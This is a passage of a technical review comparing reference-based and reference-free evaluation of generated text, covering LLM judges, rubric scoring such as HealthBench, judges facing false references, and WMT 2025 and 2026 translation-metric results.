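RefEval is 6.8 points more accurate than the basic LLMBar prompt. Better wording alone accounts for 1.4 of those points, raising accuracy from 72.3% to 73.7%. Adding the reference and the instructions for using it accounts for the other 5.4. The older prompts gained only about 2 points from the same references.

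Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to RefEval's more explicit guidance on how to use the reference. That is plausible, but HREF's prompt also tells the judge to compare each answer with the reference for facts, naturalness and adherence to the instruction. The experiments don't show which sentences in RefEval's prompt caused the difference.

#### Where the gain occurs

The results for each dataset make the average less tidy.

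| Dataset | LLMBar prompt, no reference | HREF prompt, no reference | Shi and colleagues' prompt, no reference | RefEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar-Natural | 83.1% | 84.1% | 83.4% | 86.8% |
| LLMBar-Adversarial | 61.7% | 54.0% | 67.8% | 74.9% |
| MT-Bench | 74.6% | 76.5% | 70.9% | 76.7% |
| InstruSum | 70.2% | 70.8% | 71.0% | 74.5% |
| HREF | 72.0% | 77.3% | 75.4% | 82.7% |

On MT-Bench, RefEval is only 0.2 points better than HREF's reference-free prompt. Its lead over Shi and colleagues' own reference-free prompt is much larger, but that prompt did unusually badly on MT-Bench, perhaps because it demands brief answers without explanation. The gains on LLMBar-Adversarial and HREF are more convincing, since RefEval beats every reference-free prompt on both by a clear margin.

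The data also leave out many of the cases in which people disagree. The MT-Bench pairs exclude ties, and the InstruSum pairs include only those with perfect annotator agreement. The HREF pairs leave out brainstorming and open questions, partly because judgments of them are more subjective. The study therefore shows that references help a judge find the better answer when people mostly agree on which one it is. It provides less evidence about stories or advice, where two good answers can differ completely.

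References also raised the judges' agreement with one another from 76.6% to 81.4% of cases. This increase adds little to the accuracy figures, because judges that are right more often must also agree more often. If two judges make independent errors, raising the accuracy of both from 73.7% to 79.1% raises their agreement by 5.7 points, slightly more than the observed 4.8.

#### Strong judges gain little from ordinary references

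Weak judges gained the most from RefEval. Mistral-Nemo rose from 63.7% to 73.2% and Llama-3.1-8B from 71.8% to 79.4%, while Llama-3.1-70B rose only from 85.6% to 85.9%. Qwen2.5-14B dropped from 83.3% to 82.4%, which contradicts Shi and colleagues' statement that RefEval improved on the reference-free prompts for every model.

GPT-4o gained almost nothing from references it had written itself. Its accuracy was 86.8% without a reference, 87.6% with RefEval and 84.6% with RefMatch. A strong judge is apparently less accurate when it has to reward resemblance to one answer instead of using its own knowledge of what other answers would be good.

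Better references can still help such a judge. An expert rewrote 23 of GPT-4o's references for LLMBar-Adversarial without seeing the candidate answers. RefEval's accuracy then rose from 86.8% to 88.4% with GPT-4o as the judge, a gain of about 5 of the 319 pairs, and from 86.7% to 88.6% with GPT-4.1. But the researchers had picked these 23 cases from GPT-4o's errors, so GPT-4o's accuracy on them could hardly fall.

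Poor references did not appear to hurt performance in a smaller test on four of the datasets. Llama-3.1-70B scored 83.2% without a reference, 83.4% with references from a weak 7-billion-parameter model, and 85.6% with references from GPT-4o. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B gained 2.1 points even with the weak model's references.

Extra references helped less than the results with BLEU would suggest. Shi and colleagues had each judge decide several times, with a reference from a different model each time, and took the majority vote. Accuracy rose from 81.4% with one reference to 82.2% with three and 82.3% with five. Putting three references into a single prompt worked worse than using one with RefEval or RefMatch. A judge, like a trained metric, depends less on a second wording, and several long texts in one prompt may be harder to use.

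#### References in training

Shi and colleagues also used reference-guided judges to train models. DeepSeek-V3 wrote references for 60,000 instructions, for about 40 dollars, and Llama-3-8B first learned to imitate them. Llama-3-8B then wrote five answers to each instruction, used the reference to compare every pair of answers, and was trained to prefer its best answer to its worst. For comparison, the researchers also chose the best and worst answers in other ways. The scores come from two benchmarks in which a language model compares the trained model's answers with GPT-4's.

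| How the training picked the better answer | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the references only | 53.9 | 42.2 |
| ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 |
| BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 |
| The model as judge, no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 |
| The model as judge, with the reference | 73.1 | 58.7 |
| ArmoRM, a trained reward model | 73.9 | 58.6 |

ROUGE, BERTScore and the reference-guided judge all had the same references, so the judge's advantage comes from how it used them. The reference helped substantially with coding and maths. Its benefit for creative tasks was smaller with a second model, Qwen2.5-7B. Language models also did the final scoring, so some of these gains could reflect preferences that the judges share. Human ratings would be a better test.

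### References for long pieces of writing

*RAVEL* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a reference is useful even for judging fiction and essays, where one would expect it to be least useful because there are so many ways to write them well. Its benchmark, built from professional writing in Chinese and English, has four tasks: filling a gap in a text, revising a draft, expanding an outline, and writing a whole piece from a short instruction. The judge, GPT-5.2, normally receives a reference, a scoring rubric and a list of traits. To measure what each contributes, the researchers removed one at a time and checked how often the judge's scores put two outputs in the same order as human ratings did.

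| What the judge saw | Filling a gap | Revising | Expanding an outline | Whole piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 88% | 90% | 88% | 92% |
| No rubric | 76% | 74% | 78% | 72% |
| No traits | 78% | 78% | 82% | 76% |
| No reference | 72% | 64% | 64% | 56% |

Removing the reference reduced the judge's performance the most on every task. Without it, the judge did little better than chance on whole pieces, even though that task allows the most freedom.

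The way the team built the benchmark may explain part of this. They started from the finished human text and used a prompt to get an instruction that would lead a model to reproduce it "as closely as possible" in theme, tone and organisation. The reference therefore contains details of the intended result that the short instruction leaves out. For the revision task, experts compared a draft with the reference and wrote criticism to steer the draft towards it. Real users' requests are not derived from an existing text, so a reference may help less when judging responses to them.

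Removing the reference from a prompt designed around it is also a harsher test than using a good prompt written without one. The samples look small, too. The team drew 50 instructions for each task, and every percentage in the table is a multiple of 2, which suggests 50 comparisons per task. If so, the 56% has a margin of error of about 14 points. The drop for whole pieces is too large to be chance, but the ranking of the smaller effects is less certain.

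*HoWToBench* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a related Chinese benchmark, shows that a judge can use a reference in ways that ROUGE can't. Thirty-six annotators with writing backgrounds rated the output of nine models on 221 instructions. The paper's own judging method, Tree-of-Writing, uses references together with detailed criteria. The figures are Pearson correlations between the metrics' average scores for the nine models and people's average scores.

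| Method | Completing a text | Writing from an outline | Open writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, single words | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.87 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| BLEURT | 0.19 | −0.25 | −0.45 |
| Tree-of-Writing, with GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

ROUGE-L does as well as the judge when the task is to restore missing paragraphs. The surrounding text limits what can go in the gap, so resemblance to the missing passage is a reasonable sign of quality. When the writer has more freedom, ROUGE-L's correlation falls sharply, while the judge's hardly changes. Some of the judge's advantage comes from its criteria. The correlations are also imprecise because they are based on only nine models.

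Models wrote 10.5% of the references in this benchmark. Experts compared each human-written original with texts by GPT-4o, GLM-4-Plus and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and when they preferred a model's text, it became the reference. This raises the quality of the references, but the benchmark also tests those three models. On some instructions, a model is therefore judged against a reference it wrote, and its new answer may resemble that reference simply because the same model produced both.

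### References that conflict with what the judge knows

A reference can correct a judge's mistake only if the judge follows the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference*, using short factual questions from four datasets. They replaced each correct reference with a false one and wrote a sentence-length answer to match each version. The judge had to decide whether an answer agreed with the reference it was given. When given the false reference, it should therefore mark the matching answer correct and the true answer incorrect.

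Some of the false references were random names or terms of the same type, so a question about a football goalkeeper might get the name of someone unconnected to football. Others were plausible mistakes generated by GPT-5, such as a different goalkeeper. The table shows accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions on which most of the 13 judges did worst.

| Judge | True references | Random false references | Plausible false references |
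|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92–96% | 36.2% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 92–99% | 49.3% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 99% | 85.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 49.8% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5 | 98–99% | 95.3% | 98.1% |

Half of the answers match the reference, so a judge that marked every answer incorrect would score 50%. GPT-4o scored no higher than 50% when given random false references. The most common failure was rejecting an answer that matched the false reference.

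The judges understood the task. When the researchers chose a false reference that matched the judge's own mistaken belief, accuracy was nearly the same as with the true reference. Failures were more common when the false reference named a famous person and less common for facts that change quickly, about which a model probably has weaker beliefs.

Prompting only partly solved the problem. With random references, a firmer instruction to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's loss of accuracy on SciQ from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points. Step-by-step reasoning helped a little when the references were plausible. Reasoning gives the model more opportunity to draw on what it learned in training.

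Lee and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of language model judges, but their GPT-5 results don't fit that conclusion. Its accuracy fell by at most 2.8 points on each of the four datasets. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B also did far better than the ordinary one. Size alone didn't help, but something in how developers train reasoning models apparently does. The problem matters most for the older and cheaper judges that many teams still run.

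It is also debatable whether a judge should always follow the reference. Outside an experiment, an absurd reference for a science question is most likely a mistake in the dataset, and a careful human grader would query it. But a judge that replaces the reference with its own answer without flagging it no longer measures what the user asked for. It might be better for the judge to grade by the reference and report any conflict separately.

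The danger is greater when the reference is right and the judge's knowledge is out of date or applies to another country. The judges deferred more readily on fast-changing facts, which is reassuring. Still, a team that relies on references to correct its judge can easily test whether this works by swapping a few dozen of them and checking whether the verdicts change.

### A reference made to fit the response

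Even a judge that relies on a good reference may penalise an answer for taking a different approach. *RevisEval*, by Qiyuan Zhang, Yufei Wang and colleagues (2024), avoids this by making a new reference for every response. A language model revises the response to improve it, and the result, called a "response-adapted reference", serves as the reference for judging the original.

The hangover sentence shows why this could help. Suppose the reviser corrects "but he is not sick he has only one powerful cat" to "but he is not sick he has only a powerful hangover", and leaves "he isn't sick though just badly hung over" alone because nothing is wrong with it.

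| Candidate | BLEU with the original reference | BLEU with its own revision |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong translation (cat) | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| Correct paraphrase | 0 | 1 |

With the revisions, BLEU ranks the paraphrase higher, because the only differences left are the reviser's corrections. The same idea works with a judge in place of BLEU, and *RevisEval* reports improvements for both.

The score now depends on the reviser. If it hasn't learned that *Kater* can mean a hangover, it may leave "cat" in the translation, and the wrong translation will also get a perfect score. If it makes stylistic changes to good sentences, it lowers the score of a correct answer. Showing the reviser an ordinary reference could supply the missing knowledge, but then somebody has to write one. Revising also takes an extra model call per response, whereas a fixed reference can serve for any number of systems.

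### Criteria that many answers can meet

Another way to keep the information in a reference is to list what a good answer must contain. Researchers call such a list a rubric. For the hangover sentence, the rubric might require the translation to say that the man isn't ill and that he has a bad hangover. Both the original reference and the loose paraphrase meet these criteria, but the sentence with the cat fails the second. Unlike general criteria such as "coherence", the items in a rubric can be specific to one source.

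OpenAI's *HealthBench*, by Arora, Wei and colleagues (2025), is a large example. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, and 262 physicians wrote criteria for judging the next reply in each. There are 48,562 different criteria. Each one carries between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things that a reply should not do. A language model, GPT-4.1, decides whether the reply meets each criterion, and the program adds up the points:

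score = points earned / highest possible total

A hypothetical rubric for replies to someone describing chest pain gives 7 points for advising them to call an ambulance, 5 for asking about other symptoms, 3 for using plain language, and −6 for recommending an unsuitable drug. The highest possible total is 15. A plainly worded reply that advises calling an ambulance but doesn't ask about symptoms earns 10 of 15 points, a score of 0.67. If it also recommends the drug, it earns 4 points and scores 0.27. Replies with different wording can all get full marks, and anyone using the rubric can see why a reply lost points.

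The judge's task is also narrower than in an ordinary comparison, because it only has to decide whether a reply contains a certain piece of medical advice, not what good advice would be. To test how well GPT-4.1 does this, the researchers compared its decisions with physicians' decisions on a set of criteria that recur across many conversations. They used the macro F1, which averages the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met", so that a judge can't do well by always giving the more common answer. GPT-4.1 scored about 0.71. In five of the benchmark's seven conversation themes, it agreed with physicians better than the average physician did.

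A macro F1 of 0.71 is far from perfect agreement, and the comparison with physicians partly reflects how much they disagree with each other. The test also covers only decisions on single criteria, so it doesn't show whether the physicians chose the right criteria and weights, or whether patients would prefer the reply with the higher total.

#### Combining the criteria

When a judge combines several criteria into one score, the result depends on how much weight each criterion gets. Feng and colleagues noticed that a judge left to choose the weights itself changed them from one run to the next. In Tree-of-Writing, a language model first sets explicit weights for the instruction. Logic, for example, can count for more in an argumentative essay than in a story. The judge then scores each criterion separately, and a program calculates the weighted total.

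For the three writing tasks combined, the correlation with human scores was 0.93 with these weights and 0.89 with equal ones. Kendall's τ rose from 0.61 to 0.83, so the weighted version ranked about 33 of the 36 pairs of models correctly, instead of 29.

The separate scores also made the method better at penalizing damaged texts. The researchers damaged 50 generated texts, for example by repeating paragraphs or turning them into poems when the task called for another genre. Tree-of-Writing lowered its average score after every kind of damage. A judge that chose and combined its own criteria gave the poems a higher score than the originals. BLEU rose from 24.7 to 28.9 when paragraphs were repeated, perhaps because the extra length reduced the brevity penalty.

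#### What a rubric leaves out

A rubric covers only what its writers thought of, so a reply can meet every criterion and lose no points for a dangerous error that none of them covers. A reference has a similar gap, but a judge can at least notice that the error doesn't appear in it. In *RAVEL*, removing only the rubric lowered the judge's accuracy by an average of 14.5 points, and removing only the reference lowered it by 25.5. The rubric and the reference seem to carry partly different information, at least for long pieces of writing.

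Rubrics also take expert time to write, and writing a separate one for each source can cost as much as writing a reference, or more. A language model could write them more cheaply, but a model that can't answer a question correctly is unlikely to list what a correct answer has to include.

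## Both kinds of metric tested on the same outputs

The fairest way to compare the two kinds of metric is to have both score the same outputs, then check the scores against the same human ratings. WMT does this every year for translation. From 2022 to 2024, metrics trained on human ratings beat BLEU each time, and the organisers called their 2022 report *Stop Using BLEU*. But these tests covered only three language pairs a year and used mostly single sentences. The 2025 test was much broader, and the old metrics did far better in it.

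### WMT 2025

Lavie and colleagues tested 16 language pairs, including English into Bhojpuri, Maasai and Egyptian Arabic. Professional translators wrote references from scratch for 14 of them. The texts were news, short stories, social media posts and transcripts of speech, and a program that estimates difficulty from the source alone selected those likely to be hardest to translate. Segments were as long as paragraphs. People rated the output of about 20 translation systems for each language pair, using MQM for two pairs and ESA for the rest.

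The 48 metrics included old baselines, entries from research teams, and 12 general-purpose language models that the organisers prompted for a score without a reference. The table gives averages over the 14 pairs with references. SPA measures agreement on systems, and segment accuracy is tie-calibrated. TASER prompts OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to assess translations.

| Metric | Uses a reference | SPA | Segment accuracy |
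|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | no | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| TASER-No-Ref | no | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| Claude 4 | no | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | yes | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25-Ref | yes | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| COMET-22 | yes | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| MetricX-25-QE | no | 0.681 | 0.524 |
| CometKiwi-22 | no | 0.526 | 0.484 |

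GPT-4.1 has the highest SPA without using a reference, but it does worse than BLEU on single segments. YiSi-1 and chrF have the highest segment accuracies. The trained metrics, which won in earlier years, trail the string metrics at both the system and segment levels.

Segment accuracies of about 0.55 are better than they look, because ties in the human scores limit the accuracy of any metric that never ties. One of the organisers' control metrics uses only the source, so it gives every translation of that source the same score and every pair counts as a tie. Its accuracy is 0.193, which should mean that the human scores tied on about 19% of pairs. A metric that never tied and ordered pairs at random would get half of the rest right, for an accuracy of about 0.40. A metric that never tied and ordered all of the rest correctly would reach 0.81.

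On this scale, Claude 4 does worse than guessing on segments, even though it ranks whole systems very well. This is probably because it gives many translations exactly the same score. A judge that tied half of all pairs at random and ordered the rest as well as YiSi-1 does would get only 0.38. Tie calibration can't fix this, because it merges close scores but can't separate equal ones. Equal scores do much less harm over a whole test set, since the remaining segments still show which system is ahead.

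Another control metric takes only the candidate as input. Its SPA is 0.572 and its segment accuracy is 0.494, both higher than CometKiwi-22's. A metric that uses the source should do better than one that can only score whether the output looks like good writing.

### Matched pairs

GPT-4.1 and chrF differ in many ways besides their use of a reference, so comparing them tells us little about what the reference adds. The table shows three pairs of metrics that come closer to isolating its effect. Each cell lists the version with a reference first. The last column repeats the system-level test without the translation systems that developers had probably tuned on automatic metrics.

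| Pair | SPA | Segment accuracy | SPA, tuned systems removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TASER-Ref and TASER-No-Ref | 0.846 / 0.833 | 0.549 / 0.499 | 0.840 / 0.836 |
| MetricX-25-Ref and MetricX-25-QE | 0.727 / 0.681 | 0.539 / 0.524 | 0.749 / 0.747 |
| COMET-22 and CometKiwi-22 | 0.709 / 0.526 | 0.539 / 0.484 | 0.770 / 0.551 |

The reference-based version scores higher in every comparison, but by very different amounts. TASER's gap is mainly on single segments, where it is 0.050, and much of that may come from something other than the reference. The TASER team also submitted TASER-Ref scores for English–Italian and English–Maasai, which had no references, and TASER-Ref still beat TASER-No-Ref by 0.528 to 0.493 on segments and by 0.738 to 0.710 on systems. The two versions must therefore differ in some other way.

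The MetricX comparison is the best controlled of the three because both versions start from the same language model, Gemma 3 12B. Using a reference improves MetricX's results by 0.046 at the system level and 0.015 at the segment level.

COMET-22 and CometKiwi-22 have the widest gap, even though they were trained on the same human ratings. But they start from different language models and combine the texts differently, so the gap can't be attributed to the reference alone.

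#### Systems tuned on metrics

A translation system trained to score well on a metric can get a higher score than the quality of its translations warrants. To see how much this affected the results, Lavie and colleagues recalculated SPA using only systems unlikely to have been trained this way, mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services.

COMET-22 rose from 0.709 to 0.770 and MetricX-25-QE from 0.681 to 0.747. The scores of chrF, YiSi-1 and GPT-4.1, which few developers would use as a training target, changed by less than 0.01. The control metric that takes only the candidate as input rose the most, from 0.572 to 0.684. Perhaps text that scores well on one trained metric tends to score well on others trained on similar ratings.

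For MetricX, the advantage of having a reference almost disappears in this comparison, falling from 0.046 to 0.002. The reference may have helped mainly by making the score harder to exploit. This would fit Deutsch and colleagues' argument that a system can compute a reference-free score in advance but can only approximate a reference-based one. For the COMET pair, however, the gap grew from 0.183 to 0.219.

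Removing systems also changes which comparisons remain, and that alone can move a score. The score for Command R7B, a small language model used as a judge, fell by 0.090, and it is hard to believe that tuning a translation system against it caused the fall. A change of 0.06 for one metric would therefore be weak evidence, but nearly all the metrics trained on human ratings rose together, which is more convincing.

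Tuning explains much, but not all, of COMET-22's poor result. Without the tuned systems, chrF's lead over COMET-22 shrinks from 0.080 to 0.016. MetricX-25-Ref is still 0.037 behind chrF.

Lavie and colleagues advise developers not to evaluate versions of a system with any metric used in its training. The same problem affects systems that generate several translations and use a metric to choose one. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), which ranked the competitors by automatic metrics before the human ratings arrived, warns that its ranking may favour such systems.

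#### Good and poor references

WMT's raters also scored the human references, without treating them as correct. The reference was alone in the top group in five language pairs, including English into Egyptian Arabic, Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese. In three others it ranked in the middle: 9th to 11th of 19 for English–Russian, 11th to 13th of 19 for English–Chinese, and 9th to 12th of 21 for Czech–German.

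Lavie and colleagues compared each metric's average system-level agreement in these two groups. A negative number means the metric did worse where the reference ranked low.

| Metric | Uses a reference | Change in SPA |
|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | yes | −0.163 |
| chrF | yes | −0.152 |
| BLEU | yes | −0.151 |
| BERTScore | yes | −0.148 |
| COMET-22 | yes | −0.043 |
| GPT-4.1 | no | −0.030 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | no | +0.199 |
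| Command R7B | no | +0.201 |

Bad references can't explain all of the differences in the table. The last two rows include a gain of 0.20 for a judge that never reads the reference. The languages changed as well, and a small language model probably knows Russian, Chinese and German far better than Icelandic or Estonian.

The translation systems also differ in quality between the two groups. A reference is more likely to rank first where machine translation is still weak, and the systems for those languages are probably further apart in quality and easier to rank. Every metric's agreement could therefore be lower in the other group, which might explain GPT-4.1's small loss. The string and embedding metrics lost about 0.12 more than GPT-4.1 did, so a poor reference probably does hurt them. Eight language pairs are too few to show exactly how much.

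COMET-22 lost much less than YiSi-1, although both use the reference. COMET-22 also uses the source, and its training on human ratings may have kept it from depending entirely on the reference translation.

#### Why the string metrics did so well

Lavie and colleagues don't claim to have explained why the old baselines did well. They mention several possible reasons, namely the longer, harder texts, the wider choice of languages, the smaller number of segments and the wider range of translation quality. They also checked whether SPA was responsible by switching to ordinary pairwise accuracy. Changing the system-level statistic made almost no difference, with YiSi-1 going from 0.791 to 0.795 and chrF from 0.789 to 0.783.

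Long segments may favour string metrics for reasons unrelated to their use of references. A paragraph gives chrF many more words to match, so a single chance match or mismatch in word choice affects the score less. Trained metrics, by contrast, learned mostly from ratings of single sentences.

The choice of segments may also have helped. To save effort, WMT had people rate only the half of the inputs whose translations differed most between systems, as measured by chrF. If two translations differ by one word, with "hangover" in one and "cat" in the other, chrF scores them as nearly identical, so the input is likely to be left out. chrF handles such cases worst. Lavie and colleagues do not suggest this cause, and its effect is hard to estimate because the other half of the inputs has no human ratings.

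#### Finding the disasters

The ranking of metrics changes again when the aim is to catch unusable translations. In 2025, some systems wrote in the wrong language, dialect or script, such as Serbian in Latin letters when the task called for Cyrillic. They still reached the human evaluation because the automatic filter flagged no major problem.

Lavie and colleagues called a translation catastrophic if its ESA score was below 10, and chose for each metric the cut-off that best separated these translations from the rest. The table shows the resulting F1, which balances the share of catastrophic translations found against the share of flagged translations that were false alarms.

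| Rater | Bhojpuri | Serbian |
|---|---|---|
| Second human annotator | 78% | 86% |
| Claude 4 | 61% | 73% |
| CometKiwi-22 | 58% | 55% |
| MetricX-25-Ref | 47% | 51% |
| MetricX-25-QE | 45% | 51% |
| chrF | 36% | 17% |
| COMET-22 | 30% | 42% |

CometKiwi-22, one of the worst metrics for ranking systems, is among the best here and clearly beats COMET-22. The reference makes hardly any difference for MetricX. Claude 4 comes closest to the human annotator despite its very poor segment accuracy, because a judge that gives hundreds of translations the same score can still score the very bad ones much lower. The chrF figure for Serbian is odd, because a translation in Latin letters should share almost no characters with a Cyrillic reference.

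A high F1 score on this test doesn't always show that a metric can detect catastrophic translations. In Egyptian Arabic, every metric scored at least 76%, including the control metric, which doesn't use the translation. About 61% of the translations seem to have been catastrophic, so flagging every translation would give an F1 of 76%.

#### How large a difference has to be

A developer usually has two scores and wants to know whether the gap between them matters. Lavie and colleagues estimated, for each metric, the gap at which there is an 80% chance that human ratings would show a statistically significant difference in the same direction. The gap is 3.0 points for BLEU, 2.8 for chrF, 0.017 for COMET-22, 2.3 for MetricX-25-Ref, 4.2 for TASER-Ref and 6.1 for GPT-4.1.

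These thresholds are stricter than an ordinary significance test on the metric's own scores. A gap of 0.87 BLEU has an 80% chance of being significant on that test, but this only means that the gap would probably appear again with a different sample of segments. So would a gap that arose because one system's style was closer to the reference's. The organisers stress that their thresholds are an aid to intuition and don't replace significance tests or human ratings.

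### WMT 2026

#### References without translators

The organisers of WMT26 (2026) stopped using references that people had translated from scratch. For some language pairs, people corrected machine translations instead. For others, a program produced pseudo-references by picking the best of several machine translations.

*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes building pseudo-references for 16 language pairs, ten of which had no reference that humans had helped produce. Seven language models translated 3,277 documents with up to five prompts. Three reference-free metrics (MetricX-24, CometKiwi and xCOMET) scored the translations, and a program kept one for each document.

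When translations were chosen by a simple average of the ranks from two of the metrics, 154 of them appeared to be in the wrong language. Nine of these were false alarms because the language identifier confused Indonesian with Malay. The count was 54 of 198 for English–Kazakh, nearly all of them Russian, and 63 of 198 for English–Belarusian, mostly Ukrainian. The metrics had ranked fluent text in a better-resourced language above a correct translation. Comparing the top three candidates with one another still left 87, because several models sometimes made the same mistake and their outputs seemed to confirm each other.

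The final method standardises each candidate's MetricX score and subtracts a penalty if the text seems to be in the wrong language:

adjusted score = standardised score − 3 × the identifier's confidence

This removed every translation the identifier had flagged. Later human ratings show that the references still varied in quality. They were as good as the strongest competitors where the program had kept a leading model's output, but elsewhere they scored as much as 17 ESA points lower.

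Pseudo-references blur the distinction between the two kinds of metric. If MetricX chooses the reference and chrF then compares a candidate with it, chrF measures closeness to an output that a reference-free metric scored highly. Any bias in MetricX carries over to the chrF scores, and systems that resemble the seven models may get an advantage.

*REBEAL* (2026) argues that ordinary human references are no longer the best translations and that metrics don't detect this. WMT therefore shouldn't necessarily go back to using them.

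#### The results

The human ratings used a new version of ESA, described in *Contrastive ESA* (2026), in which annotators see several translations of the same text on one screen and rate them together. This makes it easier to be consistent about small differences. WMT26 showed annotators three translations at a time.

Tencent's report on its translation models, *Hy-MT3* (2026), reproduces part of the official results for the eight language pairs the organisers prioritised. The segment-level measure, Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP), is also new. It correlates the difference between a metric's scores for two translations with the difference between the human scores for the same two translations.

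| Metric | Uses a reference | PDP, segments | SPA, systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | no | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | no | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET-22 | yes | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | yes | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| xCOMET-XXL | yes | 0.540 | 0.822 |
| Gemba-poly (Llama 3.3 70B) | no | 0.510 | 0.884 |
| BERTScore | yes | 0.496 | 0.858 |
| CometKiwi-22 | no | 0.426 | 0.724 |

Reference-free judges now lead at both levels, and by a wide margin on segments. Better models are one obvious reason. The new measure, PDP, is probably another, because it penalizes a judge only slightly for giving two translations the same score when people see little difference between them, while the 2025 measure would count that tie as a complete miss. The references also changed, which could have hurt the metrics that need them. The results don't show how much each change contributed.

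Some reference-free metrics do poorly. Gemba-poly with an older language model scores below chrF at both the segment and system levels, and CometKiwi-22 is last at both. COMET-22, which uses references, beats CometKiwi-22 by 0.184 on segments and 0.138 on systems, so even references that come from machine translation seem to carry useful information for this type of metric.

The string metrics have not collapsed either. On whole systems, chrF remains ahead of COMET-22, xCOMET and BERTScore.

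The *WMT26* programme lists the official findings under the subtitle *Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators*. Tencent's selection leaves out Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, two open models the organisers had planned to test, so it doesn't show how competitive they were.

Tencent also claims a narrow win for its own method, TransRubric, which has Gemini 3.6 Flash check a translation against a list of error types. At the segment level, TransRubric scored 0.744, compared with 0.736 for the same model with the organisers' setup. At the system level it scored lower, 0.920 compared with 0.924. Both differences are tiny, and Tencent ran this test itself after the competition.

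People also find it hard to rank translations that are close in quality, as a smaller test in the same report shows. Ten annotators with degrees or courses in English scored three translations of each of 217 Chinese and English texts. Translation experts then revised the scores, and the average of the revised scores served as the correct answer. The annotators picked the better of two translations 54.7% of the time on average, and TransRubric did so 59.9% of the time. The annotators had an advantage, because the correct answer came from revised versions of their own scores.

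### Summaries, data and dialogue

No other task has a yearly test like WMT's. Sheng and colleagues (2024) made the broadest comparison in *Is Reference Necessary in the Evaluation of NLG Systems?*, running both kinds of metric on eight data sets that include summaries, descriptions of structured data, and dialogue. Overall, the reference-free metrics agreed better with people and were more sensitive to bad writing, but their advantage varied with the task and the quality of the texts. They recommend testing a reference-free metric before using it on a new task, especially if the input has an unusual form or the acceptable answers vary greatly.

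Unusual inputs are a problem for reference-free metrics because these metrics have to process the input directly. A model trained on articles may not be able to interpret a table of facts, whereas a reference already puts those facts into sentences. The warning about tasks with varied answers is less intuitive, since a single reference works worst on those tasks. But a reference-free metric still has to predict which of the many possible answers people would like.

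*Lexara-RF* (September 2026) reports that reference-free scores were statistically indistinguishable from reference-based ones on 11 of 13 dimensions. This is encouraging for anyone without references, but it doesn't show that the scores are equivalent, because even a large difference can fail to reach significance when there are few examples or the ratings are noisy. For stronger evidence, researchers could decide beforehand how large a difference matters and then test whether the real one is smaller.

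### Why the order of the metrics keeps changing

A large test set averages out a metric's random errors, as it does for BLEU, but not a consistent bias towards one system. One metric can therefore be more accurate on single segments while another is more accurate on whole systems. In an invented example, system A is really 3 points better than system B on average. Metric P's estimate of the difference on each segment has a random error of about 20 points and a bias of 1 point towards B. Metric Q's estimate has a random error of only 10 points but a bias of 4 points towards B. Over 400 segments, the random errors shrink to about 1 point for P and 0.5 for Q, so P correctly shows A ahead by about 2 points, while Q wrongly shows B ahead by about 1. On a single segment where A is 10 points better, P gets the order right about 67% of the time and Q about 73%.

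In 2025, GPT-4.1 gave coarse scores to single translations but showed little bias between systems. A trained metric is biased toward some systems if they have been optimized to score well on it.

The range of quality in the outputs affects a metric's results as much as the level does. Across all the translations that Kanojia and colleagues generated, the three reference-free metrics correlated with one another at 0.79 to 0.87, because all three separated usable translations from broken ones. The researchers also tested the metrics on just the best-rated translation of each of 1,409 paragraphs from the 2025 data, where the correlation with human scores was 0.50 for MetricX-24, 0.17 for xCOMET and 0.07 for CometKiwi. A study that compares only strong systems would therefore find xCOMET and CometKiwi nearly useless, even though all three metrics could look excellent in a study with many bad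 outputs.

Reference-based metrics also become less reliable once outputs are as good as the reference, because an output's distance from the reference then indicates little about its quality. Machine translation reached this point in some languages before others, which is one reason the same metric can do well for Icelandic and badly for Russian.

How far an output can differ from the reference without being worse depends on the task. Good translations stay close enough to the reference that chrF is still useful in 2026. Good conversational replies can differ much more, so ignoring the reference does less harm to a judge's evaluation there than on a factual question the judge can't answer.

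Subject matter can change the result even within translation. In *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues (2026) tested metrics on texts about chemistry, a domain missing from the metrics' training data. The metrics' agreement with human annotators was 0.78 to 0.83, well below the 0.96 agreement among the annotators. Schmidt and colleagues recommend making this comparison because some domains are easier to rate than others.
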